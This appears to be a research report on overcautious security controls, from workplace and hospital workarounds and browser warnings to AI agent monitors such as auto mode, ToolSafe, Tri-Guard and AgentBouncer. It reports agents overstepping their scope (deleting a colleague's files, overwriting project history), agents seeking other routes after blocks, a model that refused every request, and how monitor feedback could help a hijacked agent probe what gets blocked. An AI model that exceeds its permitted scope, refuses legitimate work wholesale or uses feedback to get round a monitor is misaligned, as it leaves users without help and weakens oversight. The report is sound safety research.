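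The harm from delay is the finding that most clearly applies to agents, because it depends on the task and not on who performs it. A patient who needs an antibiotic is at risk whether a doctor or an automated system fails to order it. An agent that can revise its plan after a monitor blocks it may recover within seconds, while the delays in the warfarin trial lasted days. But if the block ends the run and nobody notices, the delay could last much longer.

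Agents may also have less power to challenge a wrong block than the clinicians in the trial had. The clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of the alerts and could call a pharmacist about an urgent case, yet some patients still missed treatment they needed.

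## How workers respond to security tools that block too much

The clinicians in the warfarin trial could phone the pharmacy when the computer blocked a drug their patient urgently needed. But an office worker who can't open a shared folder may have to wait a week for permission, even when colleagues need the files today. Many people in this position find a workaround. Researchers have studied such workarounds since the 1990s, and a leading explanation is that people weigh the effort security takes against the work they have to do.

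### The compliance budget

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, challenged the view that employees break password rules out of carelessness. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half the respondents said they wrote passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

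Employees often blamed the rules. One had to choose a new password every month and so wrote it down. Another said that constant changes led people to pick passwords that were easy to guess. Security staff took such behaviour as proof that users were careless, so they made the rules stricter, which encouraged more workarounds. Getting round one rule also lowered people's regard for the others. But employees did care about security. At the construction company, where they could see the threats for themselves, they protected their own passwords carefully.

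Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) developed these ideas into a theory in *The Compliance Budget*, after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. In their theory, security is rarely anyone's main task, so each security demand places a burden on the worker. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, lists physical and mental effort, delays, and the trouble of restarting interrupted work. The worker weighs these burdens against the benefits of complying, such as avoiding punishment or protecting the company. The perceived burden matters more than the measured one. Burdens also add up from one task to the next, and once they reach the worker's limit, compliance falls.

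Suppose an accountant will tolerate about 15 minutes of security work a day. Logging in takes eight minutes and encrypting files takes five. The company then installs a filter that wrongly holds two of the accountant's emails each day, and each takes five minutes to release. The total is now 23 minutes, so the accountant skips a step. If encryption is the easiest to skip, the email filter has made the accountant's files less secure.

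The theory therefore predicts that wrong blocks by one tool can reduce compliance with another, even one that is accurate and useful. It also suggests that companies should direct their staff's limited effort to where it matters most. Seventeen interviews can reveal why people stop complying, but they can't show where the limit is or how much closer one more false alarm brings someone to it.

Ignoring security advice can even make sense for the individual worker. According to Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, the researcher Cormac Herley argues that following advice takes people's time, while few of them ever become victims. For example, a one-minute check each working day adds up to about four hours a year. If the check spares one worker in 100 each year from an attack that takes 20 hours to repair, it saves the average worker only 12 minutes a year. The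 company may still want the check, because an attack can also harm its customers and other staff. A developer who approves an agent's actions faces a similar choice if checking delays their own work but most of the harm would fall on others.

### Files that people need today

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, examined the theory on a larger scale at an energy company, using 126 interviews and 1,256 survey responses. In the interviews, half of the employees said they had shared passwords to get colleagues into systems quickly, and 53% said they had moved sensitive data on personal, unencrypted drives. They usually knew they were breaking the rules. Some had little choice because the company's encrypted drives were too small for the files.

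One survey question described a situation much like a wrong block. A group had to share a large set of restricted files before a deadline, but incorrect permissions kept some members out, and fixing them would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list. Those who chose it rated it the second riskiest option. In their comments, most respondents described missing the deadline as a certain and severe loss, and the security risk as only a possible one.

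The survey can't show how many employees would have obeyed the rules, because all four options broke them. Random choice would have given each option 25%, so 32.6% is a modest preference. Still, the result shows that people may knowingly choose a riskier substitute when a control stops legitimate work.

Companies often tolerate staff breaking security rules because they reward them for finishing work. One company publicly threatens instant dismissal for breaking its main security rules, but according to one researcher, enforcing the threat would mean dismissing half the workforce every month.

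### Computer access in hospitals

Hospital staff have stronger reasons to avoid delays. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 computing and security specialists. They found that workarounds were normal and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. People shared passwords, left them in plain view, and kept computers logged in after walking away.

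The reasons were mostly practical. One doctor used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into. The doctor estimated that these logins took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. As with barcode checks, staff were usually trying to treat patients, not evade supervision.

One records system had a rule meant to ensure that patients at risk of clots received a blood thinner. It wouldn't let clinicians end a session until they had ordered the drug, even if the patient was already taking it. Clinicians therefore ordered a second dose, logged out, then logged back in to cancel the order. The second dose could have been lethal if given, so patients' safety depended on clinicians returning to cancel it.

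Koppel and colleagues also mention cases of actual harm or misuse. A technician used a doctor's PIN to create false patient reports, though it is unclear whether the doctor had shared it. Another doctor couldn't find a drug on the hospital's list, so he typed the order into a text box that other staff couldn't see, and the patient lost half his stomach. The doctor was working around a gap in the software, not a security check, but the case shows what can happen when a system offers no proper route for a legitimate request.

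The researchers collected examples but didn't count them, so the study can't show how often workarounds injure patients or let intruders in. It also can't show how many intruders the access controls keep out.

### Browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25,405,944 browser warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during normal browsing. There were three main kinds. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that may trick people into giving away information. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right site. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

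| Warning | Firefox | Chrome | Accuracy of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | Almost always correct |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | Almost always correct |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% | Often a false alarm |

People mostly obeyed the warnings that were almost always correct. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved 86% of dangerous commands. One likely reason is that browser warnings are rare. Most Chrome users see at most one SSL warning a month, while some of the testers saw more than 50 prompts in a session. A browser warning also fills the page with an instruction to leave, while a permission prompt usually presents approval as an ordinary choice.

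The higher click-through rates for SSL warnings fit the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore a warning, but they don't prove it. Many SSL warnings come from badly configured sites, and continuing is the right decision when the site is harmless, so the 70.2% click-through rate for Chrome is not an error rate.

Akhawe and Felt considered five reasons why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users.

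- **Number of clicks.** Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. But Chrome's malware warning required more clicks than Firefox's and people still bypassed it more often, so this was probably not the main cause.
- **Appearance.** Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and called the site "untrusted". In a later experiment, showing a version of this warning in Chrome raised the share of warnings that people obeyed from about 30% to 44%.
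- **Stricter blocks.** Chrome gave people no way to continue to certain important sites, such as PayPal, when the connection failed its checks. The click-through rate leaves out these cases, in which people might have been especially careful. This could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.
- **Repeated warnings.** Firefox usually stored a user's decision to continue, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%), and Chrome nine from ten (90%), although the person behaved in the same way.
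- **Different users.** Chrome may have attracted people who took more risks, but this probably explained only a few points.

A click-through rate can therefore depend as much on how a tool counts and repeats its warnings as on how careful people are. Developers face the same problem when they compare approval rates for two agent monitors.

Some of the data point to fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome accounted for 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which accounted for 18% of the warnings. People also clicked through the most common error faster. Nearly half of those who continued past an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

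Laboratory studies show that attention can fall much sooner. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly viewed security messages in a brain scanner. Their visual processing of a message dropped after one viewing and dropped a great deal after 13. This is more direct evidence of desensitisation than the hospital records, although people in a scanner have no reason to fear an attack.

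### Warnings that people obey

Google's engineers then tried to get people to obey SSL warnings without reducing the number of warnings. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned different warnings to a small share of people testing early versions of Chrome. The old warning made leaving and continuing equally prominent. The new one had simpler text, a bright button for leaving and a less visible link for continuing.

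| Warning | Share of warnings obeyed |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design on grey | 58.3% |
| New text, new design on yellow | 53.3% |

The layout accounted for nearly all of the difference. After Google released the grey version to everyone, people obeyed 62% of warnings, up from 37%. The rate was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone doesn't explain the improvement.

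But people had not learned to judge the warnings better. A survey asked them what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. Of those shown the new text, 49% chose the correct answer from two options, about the same as guessing. Felt and colleagues had wanted people to understand the warning, and when that failed, they settled for getting people to obey it.

When people obey warnings more often, they also abandon more harmless visits. Suppose that a real attack causes one SSL warning in 100 and that people obey real and false warnings equally often. Raising obedience from 37% to 62% would then lead people to abandon 2,500 more visits per 10,000 warnings, 25 of them dangerous and 2,475 harmless. This may well be worthwhile if an attack could expose a dissident to the police. The experiment can't settle whether it is, because nobody knew which warnings were real.

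Google also looked for ways to avoid repeating warnings. If someone decides that a warning is false, the browser can store that decision for a while. Storing it for longer means fewer needless warnings, but it also leaves anyone who decided wrongly exposed for longer. Weinberger and Felt used 1.6 million warnings to compare six policies, from storing the decision until the browser closed to storing it for three months. People obeyed between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the policy.

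This difference could arise without anyone becoming more careful. If people obey 56 of 100 warnings, and storing their decisions removes 20 of the 44 they would have ignored, the share obeyed rises to 56 of 80, or 70%. People still benefit from seeing fewer needless warnings. Chrome adopted a fixed time limit for stored decisions, and it also cancels a decision early if the site later passes the normal checks. Early cancellation protects someone who wrongly ignored a warning on an unsafe network and then reconnected from a safe one.

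A third approach is to remove the causes of false alarms. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) report in *Where the Wild Warnings Are* that harmless faults trigger hundreds of millions of browser warnings a month. They studied a sample of over 300 million errors and wrote rules to identify the common causes automatically, so that engineers could fix them. Unlike a more persuasive layout, these fixes reduce false alarms and require nothing from the user.

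### Code scanners and the 10% rule

Software companies use static analysis tools, which check a program for likely faults without running it. *Tricorder* (2015), a paper about Google's system for running such tools, lists high false positive rates, confusing output and poor integration among the reasons developers often don't use the tools effectively.

Google responded by showing its developers only checks with low false positive rates. According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check must produce less than 10% "effective false positives". As they work, developers can mark a result as not useful, and the team responsible then reviews the check and improves or removes it.

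An effective false positive is a warning that leads to no useful action. A warning about a real fault counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it and ignores it, but a mistaken warning doesn't count if it leads the developer to improve the code. Counting warnings this way measures whether a tool helps people, which ordinary accuracy can miss. However, it can make a good check look bad when a tired developer ignores a warning by mistake.

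How a tool presents its results also affects how developers respond. TechBeacon reports that Facebook found developers fixed over 70% of the problems its scanner reported when the reports appeared during code review. Facebook had less success when it previously ran the same analysis another way. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) recommends showing results promptly during code review, while a developer is still working on the change.

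Google's limit would be hard for an agent monitor to meet. In the earlier hypothetical example, 92% of the monitor's flags are false. To cut that share to 10%, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The limit is easier for a code scanner to meet if faults in new code are much more common than harmful actions by agents.

Dropping a noisy code check is also less risky than dropping a noisy monitor, because a reviewer or a test may still find a missed fault before the program reaches users, while an agent's action can take effect at once. None of these accounts measures how many serious faults companies miss because they removed a check, so they show how to keep developers' trust but not whether the software became safer.

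### People whose job is to check alarms

Staff in security operations centres watch an organisation's computers for attacks, so they can't simply drop a noisy tool. They investigate alarms from many tools at once. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how analysts see these alarms. The study is qualitative, so the figure in its title describes a perception, not a measured error rate. It links poor alarms to burnout and calls for alarms that analysts can interpret and act on. Hiring specialists to review an agent's flagged actions would therefore probably not remove the need to reduce false alarms.

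### When avoiding a tool causes harm

A security tool that everybody ignores leaves people as safe as they would be without it. An overcautious tool makes people less safe only if it leads them to take more risk than they otherwise would or to neglect another protection.

Some of the behaviour described above meets this condition. Employees who could open the shared files normally would have no reason to email the whole archive to a mailing list. Clinicians would not order a second dose of a blood thinner if the software let them log out. Frequent password changes may also leave people with weaker passwords than they would otherwise have chosen. By contrast, someone who clicks through a browser warning reaches the same site they would have reached without it.

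It is harder to show that these tools lead workers to neglect other protections. Adams and Sasse heard that people who got around one password rule lost respect for the rest, and Sasse concludes that adding security work and leaving staff to resolve the conflicts lowers both productivity and security. These conclusions rest mainly on interviews. A stronger test would introduce a tool that raises many false alarms in randomly chosen departments and measure whether staff there followed unrelated security rules less often.

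People may also abandon a well-guarded product for a less guarded one. Felt and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory study in which some participants asked to switch browsers because they found Firefox's SSL warning too complicated to get past. Felt and colleagues worried that their own redesign might have the same effect. They couldn't count the people who switched, so they watched for complaints. They saw none from users who couldn't find the link to continue, but people who had already switched browsers might not have complained.

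Employees might likewise switch from an approved AI tool that keeps refusing legitimate work to an unapproved one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but those users stay with the same product, and some may choose the mode for reasons other than mistaken blocks. None of the studies described here tests whether refusals drive people to other AI tools. Counting the people who use unapproved tools wouldn't settle this, because some may prefer them for their price, quality or familiarity. Researchers could instead ask employees what the approved tool refused, whether the task was legitimate and what they did next. To find out whether harm followed, researchers would also have to compare security incidents among employees who switched with those among similar employees who stayed.

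## Whether a better response to a flag removes the harm

Employees who abandon an approved tool often do so because a refusal left them no good way to finish their work. Some people think developers can avoid most of this trouble with agents by changing what happens after a flag. Anthropic's auto mode, which is widely used, is built partly on this idea. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in this mode.

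### Auto mode's second look and second chance

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, removes most wrong blocks before they reach the agent and lets the agent continue after the rest.

The slow second stage removes the harm by overturning most of the quick first stage's false alarms. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
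|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless calls came from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff. The invented leaks were 1,000 generated attempts to send private data elsewhere. The real overreach was 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set is small because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to notice. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

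In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the monitor might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Giving the monitor the agent's messages and the tools' outputs made it worse at catching overreach. Hiding the user's messages reduced misses, but the monitor then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

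Auto mode's limits of three denials in a row or twenty in total would be impractical if the first stage worked alone. At an 8.5% error rate, an agent doing only harmless work would be wrongly blocked twenty times in about 235 checked actions, and would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of three wrong blocks in a row within 200. At 0.4%, twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 actions, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but a retry often resembles the action before it, so real agents probably reach the limits sooner. Deny-and-continue is a mild response partly because the monitor makes few wrong blocks.

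Anthropic gives no figure for how often agents find another path after a wrong block, or for how safe that path is. We can therefore use the error rates to judge the monitor, but we can learn very little from them about whether responding to a flag differently would reduce the harm.

Anthropic describes the 17% miss rate as a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. In its later study, most testers approved a dangerous command, which suggests that few people review that carefully.

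### Why an outside test found far more errors

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results for auto mode, with an 81% miss rate and a 19.8% false positive rate. Its benchmark has 128 tasks in software operations, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests are deliberately unclear about what the agent may touch.

Part of the gap comes from actions the monitor never examined. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review, so every unsafe edit counted as a miss. This is a fair criticism of the pipeline, because an agent can do damage by editing a file as well as by running a command. But a better monitor would not catch unsafe edits unless Anthropic also sent those edits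 to it.

Unclear requests explain much of the remaining harm. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of three coding agents and looked only at actions that a monitor had reviewed. The monitors still approved 54% to 93% of the actions that the benchmark forbids, and they blocked forbidden actions about as often as permitted ones.

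In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the monitor approves. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that, like this one, appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. The monitors could not have applied rules they never received, but many users would expect an agent to leave a colleague's files alone without being told, so these misses shouldn't be dismissed as flaws in the test.

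Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved: before | After | Permitted actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code are unstable because its agent proposed only 24 forbidden actions. The monitor judged these three times without the added sentence and missed 13, 10 and 16. But the improvement is far larger than this variation, and both kinds of error fell in all three products.

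Using a stronger model did not remove the need for clear permission. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Clear permission also changed what the agents did. When all three repeated the full tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Few changes to what happens after a flag have produced gains this large. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would have to write such rules themselves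 or answer the agent's questions, and frequent questions could tire them as much as approval prompts do.

### Feedback in place of an abort

To find out what the response contributes, an experiment has to keep the monitor fixed and vary what follows a flag. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, came close to doing this. Their system works as follows:

1. The agent reasons about the task and proposes a tool call.
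2. Before the call runs, a monitor named TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call.
3. TS-Guard writes a short analysis. It then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a planted instruction, and how safe the call is.
4. If the call looks unsafe, the system adds this feedback to the agent's context.
5. The agent reconsiders and proposes its next step, which TS-Guard also checks.

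The researchers tested two agents, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, on three sets of tasks containing planted instructions. On average across the six combinations, attacks succeeded 70% of the time without a monitor and 5% with the feedback loop. The paper describes this 65-point drop as a 65% reduction in harmful calls. It also reports that agents completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks. The average gain in its main results is about 7 points, from 33% to 40%.

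They also put TS-Guard into LlamaFirewall, a system that ends the run when it detects an attack. In all six combinations, agents completed more tasks with feedback than with an abort, by 13 points on average, but attacks also succeeded slightly more often, by 0.8 points on average. LlamaFirewall also filters the agent's input with a second classifier, so the two setups differ in more than how they respond to a flag. The results are still good evidence that ending the run wastes work that an agent could have saved, and that letting the agent continue adds a small risk.

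The content of the feedback mattered too. In one set of tests with Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received only a safety rating and 7% when it received the full analysis. Task completion rose from 52% to 58%. Both conditions used the same monitor and agent, so the added analysis probably caused the improvement.

But feedback did not make up for an overcautious monitor. Mou and colleagues ran the same loop with two other monitors, ShieldAgent and Safiron. The second column below is derived from the accuracy and recall they report for each monitor on recorded AgentDojo steps. The other columns come from live AgentDojo runs with planted instructions.

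| Monitor in the feedback loop | Harmless steps flagged | GPT-4o: tasks completed | Qwen2.5-14B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27% | 43% |
| TS-Guard | 7% | 43% | 43% |
| Safiron | 23% | 22% | 26% |
| ShieldAgent | 54% | 25% | 26% |

With either of the less accurate monitors, both agents completed fewer tasks than with no monitor, even though they could revise every blocked call. The monitors also write different feedback, which may explain some of the gap. Still, these results count against the claim that a good response to a flag makes the false positive rate unimportant.

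### Revision as a third verdict

Tri-Guard, the monitor built by Sun and colleagues, can allow a plan, refuse it, or send it back to the agent for an update. If Tri-Guard refuses the plan, the agent declines the task and stops. If Tri-Guard sends the plan back, the agent submits a revised version for another check. If Tri-Guard still hasn't approved a plan after three such attempts, the run ends without the action.

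Long exchanges between agent and monitor were rare. Tri-Guard requested an update in 1,885 of 12,075 checks. It reached a final verdict on the next revision in 93% of these cases, and only 2.5% reached the limit. A final verdict could be a refusal, though, so these figures don't show how often revision allowed the task to succeed.

The task results suggest that it often did. The table shows averages across four agents and two kinds of planted instruction. The middle row shows results for the same loop with the model behind Tri-Guard before Sun and colleagues trained it.

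| Monitor | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Tasks the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Untrained model | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

The untrained model could also ask for updates, but it mostly refused. Offering a third verdict therefore achieves little unless the monitor has learned when to use it. Training raised task completion by 42 points, but it also raised the share of attacks that got through by about 5 points.

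Much of the benefit came from agents that attackers could easily hijack. When the planted instruction was in a tool's output, GPT-5.1 completed 70% of its tasks without a monitor and 73% with Tri-Guard, while Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 62%. Developers who use newer models will probably see gains closer to GPT-5.1's, at least against attacks this familiar.

Sun and colleagues also tested ToolSafe and found that agents using it completed only 2% to 16% of their tasks, far below the 19% to 58% that Mou and colleagues report on a version of the same benchmark. The agents and some settings differed between the two tests. Sun and colleagues describe ToolSafe's feedback as a generic hint to try safer tools, while Mou and colleagues say the agent receives the whole analysis. Each team found its own system best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either team's results.

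### Denying one operation instead of a whole command

A single command can carry out thousands of small operations, such as opening a file or contacting a server. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that can stop one of these operations and let the others run. When the agent calls a tool, the operating system pauses each operation before it takes effect. The monitor decides nearly all of them using a fixed list and a record of earlier decisions. For the rest, a language model judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. A denied operation fails with an ordinary permission error, and the rest of the command continues. When the tool finishes, the system adds a summary of the denials to the output the agent receives.

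In one test, an attacker supplied a tool that checked code changes as advertised but also secretly deleted a system file. AgentBouncer denied only the deletion, and the agent finished its work.

Joos and Pradel compared AgentBouncer with several other defences, using 340 attacks and 85 coding tasks without an attack.

| Defence | What it stops | Harmless calls affected | Harmless calls that fail | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeed |
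|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 71% | 99% |
| AgentBouncer | One operation | 3.4% | 0.25% | 73% | 11% |
| AgentSentinel | The running program | 2.5% | 2.5% | 76% | 34% |
| AgentSpec | The whole call | 26% | 26% | 64% | 29% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | The whole call | 72% | 72% | 1% | 11% |

AgentBouncer made wrong denials in 3.4% of harmless calls, but fewer than one in ten of those denials made the call fail. For example, commands that list files often look up the file owners' names. If AgentBouncer denies the lookup, the command prints a number in place of the name and carries on.

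Yet AgentSentinel, which kills the whole program, completed at least as many tasks. Its wrong blocks were rare, and the agent recovered by trying again. With only 85 tasks, the differences among completion rates of 71%, 73% and 76% could easily be due to chance. A gentler response seems to matter little for completion when wrong blocks affect 2% or 3% of calls, and telling the agent about each error doesn't save the task when they affect 72%. Joos and Pradel found the same with their own system. When they removed the language model and denied everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its tasks.

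Stopping one operation inside a command could also create a small partial state, because the rest of the command still runs. A program that handles the error badly might save an incomplete file and report success. The experiment checked whether the final code passed its tests, which would catch some of these faults but not damage elsewhere on the machine.

### Limited retries

A retry can help only if the monitor detects the problem. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave a desktop agent 45 tasks in which an easy shortcut would damage something. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but deleting the entire browsing history is quicker. The monitor returned feedback with each block and allowed two retries before ending the run.

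The agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely on its own. With the monitor, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and 2 runs ended after the retries ran out. The monitor turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another, and stopped one run that would have succeeded. The main weakness was detection. On recorded actions from tasks of this kind, the same monitor chose the right label only about half the time, so the agent seldom received feedback when it needed it.

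Retries helped more with ordinary mistakes in using tools. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) added checks for invalid arguments, skipped tools and needless calls to an agent running Claude Opus 4.5. If any check fails, the agent can revise its plan twice before the system blocks the call.

Without the checks, the agent failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With them, it completed 30 of those 151 but failed 2 of the 429 it had previously completed. That is a recovery rate of 20% and a disruption rate of 0.5%, so by the formula from *The Intervention Paradox*, the checks would help any agent that fails more than about 2% of its tasks.

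Naik and colleagues call the 0.5% a false positive rate, but it counts only otherwise successful tasks that the checks caused to fail. If a check wrongly flagged a call and the agent recovered, the task still counted as a success. The true rate of false flags may therefore be much higher, which would support the case for retries because it would mean that agents often recover. The results may also overstate how well the checks work, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the answers.

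### Hiding a tool instead of refusing it

A developer can avoid some blocks by showing an agent fewer tools, because the agent can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know about. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that works this way. While planning, OpenDev sees only tools that read information. When it hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper sees only the tools on its own list. Bui doesn't measure how this affects safety or task completion.

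*Parallax* applies the same idea to conversation. When the user is only chatting, the system loads no tools, so the agent proposes no actions and the monitor can't wrongly block any. This design doesn't prevent wrongful blocks when the agent has work to do. At its strictest setting, Parallax blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, mostly because a classifier trained on the text of attacks misclassified ordinary file writes and emails. Sending those kinds of action to a language model for closer review reduced the number to 0 of 50.

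Hiding a tool avoids harm only if the task doesn't need it. The Tool Filter defence in *AgentDyn* made most tasks fail by removing tools that the agents later needed. Hiding a tool also keeps the agent from learning that a policy forbids something. The agent then doesn't know that it should ask, and may look for another way to the same result, much as it would after an unexplained error. Hiding therefore works better for tools that are plainly irrelevant to the task than for tools the agent has a reason to use.

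### Objections to giving agents another try

Deny-and-continue helps a hijacked agent as well as an honest one. Each denial gives the agent another attempt, along with a reason that reveals something about what the monitor will block.

In tests by Mou and colleagues, fuller explanations made attacks less successful, and letting agents continue raised the attack rate only slightly. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the attackers wrote their instructions in advance and couldn't respond to the monitor's feedback. Yang and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt to feedback either. A proper test would let an attacker use each explanation to plan the next attempt, and compare full explanations with bare refusals.

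Withholding the reason is also risky, because the models that Lian and colleagues studied were more likely to look for another route after an unexplained failure than after a stated refusal. A compromise message could name the rule that the action broke and the approved way to proceed, without describing how the monitor detected the violation. None of the experiments above tests such a message.

Retries and extra checks also take time. AgentBouncer lengthened the average coding task from 60 seconds to 108 and raised model costs by 38%. Tri-Guard runs a model with nine billion parameters at every step, and each update makes the agent plan again. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, so the checks may take less time than the prompts they replace. But customers who chose auto mode may already have been using the agent more heavily.

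The most serious objection is that some of these systems reduced wrong blocks partly by letting more harm through, as auto mode's second stage and Tri-Guard's training both did. Most of the extra misses came from making the monitor more lenient. Feedback itself added few. With TS-Guard in both systems, replacing an abort with feedback let through less than one extra attack per hundred.

Reducing wrong blocks does not always increase misses. When Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope, both errors fell because the monitors had information they had previously lacked. Once the rules were clear, more facts helped further. For instance, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the monitor needs earlier tool output to know who owns the job. With the scope stated, nine monitor models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without that output and 4% with it. Anthropic withholds tool output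 from its monitor because the output could contain planted instructions, so developers who want this improvement would have to accept some of that risk or find a safer way to supply the facts.

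## When extra caution does more harm than it prevents

Auto mode's quick first stage catches more harmful actions than the full two-stage monitor, but it makes about twenty times as many wrong blocks. Which setting is safer depends on how often agents propose harmful actions, how often a wrong block leads to harm, and how bad each kind of harm is. The calculation below extends the earlier formula for net harm prevented to cover all three. It is an unpublished illustration, and some of its inputs are guesses.

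### The two sides of the balance

Averaged over every action a monitor checks, the harm it prevents is

harm prevented = *q* × *R* × (1 − *D*) × *H*.

Here *q* is the base rate, *R* is recall, *D* is the share of correct blocks after which the harm happens anyway, and *H* is the average harm of a harmful action. The harm from wrong blocks is

harm added = (1 − *q*) × *F* × (*w* × H_w + *s* × H_s).

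*F* is the false positive rate. A wrong block leads to a harmful substitute action with probability *w* and average harm H_w, and to a dangerous partial state with probability *s* and average harm H_s.

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 actions, of which 0.1% are harmful. For simplicity, assume that correct blocks always prevent the harm (*D* = 0), wrong blocks never leave a dangerous partial state (*s* = 0), and all harms are equally bad. Anthropic's error rates then give these results.

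| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 93 | 83 |
| Wrong blocks | 8,490 | 400 |
| Break-even value of *w* | 1.1% | 21% |

At the break-even value, the monitor causes as much harm as it prevents. If 5% of wrong blocks led to a harmful substitute, the first stage alone would prevent 93 harms and cause about 425, so the pipeline would be safer with no monitor. The two-stage version would prevent 83 and cause about 20.

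### The extra harm caught by a stricter setting

A strict monitor can be better than none but worse than a more lenient one. If *w* were 0.5%, the first stage alone would prevent 93 harms and cause about 42, a net gain of 51. Both stages together would prevent 83 and cause 2, a net gain of 81.

A developer choosing between the settings should therefore look only at what the stricter one adds, which is about 10 more harmful actions caught and about 8,090 more wrong blocks. The extra strictness does more harm than it prevents if more than about 1 in 780 of those extra wrong blocks leads to an equally serious harm.

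Moving to the stricter setting raises recall by 10.4 percentage points and the false positive rate by 8.1 points. Because the two increases are similar, the break-even value is only about 1.3 times the base rate, *q*. When harmful actions are rare, even a small risk from each wrong block can outweigh the benefit of catching more of them.

The simplifying assumptions favour the stricter setting. If agents still caused the harm after 20% of correct blocks, the break-even would fall to about 1 in 970. Any risk of a dangerous partial state would also count towards the break-even, so fewer harmful substitutes would be needed to reach it.

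### When blocking in doubt wins

The result changes in proportion to the base rate. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Base rate | Break-even *w*, first stage alone | Break-even *w*, both stages | Stricter setting loses if harm follows more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | Over 100% | 1 in 77 extra wrong blocks |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 21% | 1 in 780 |
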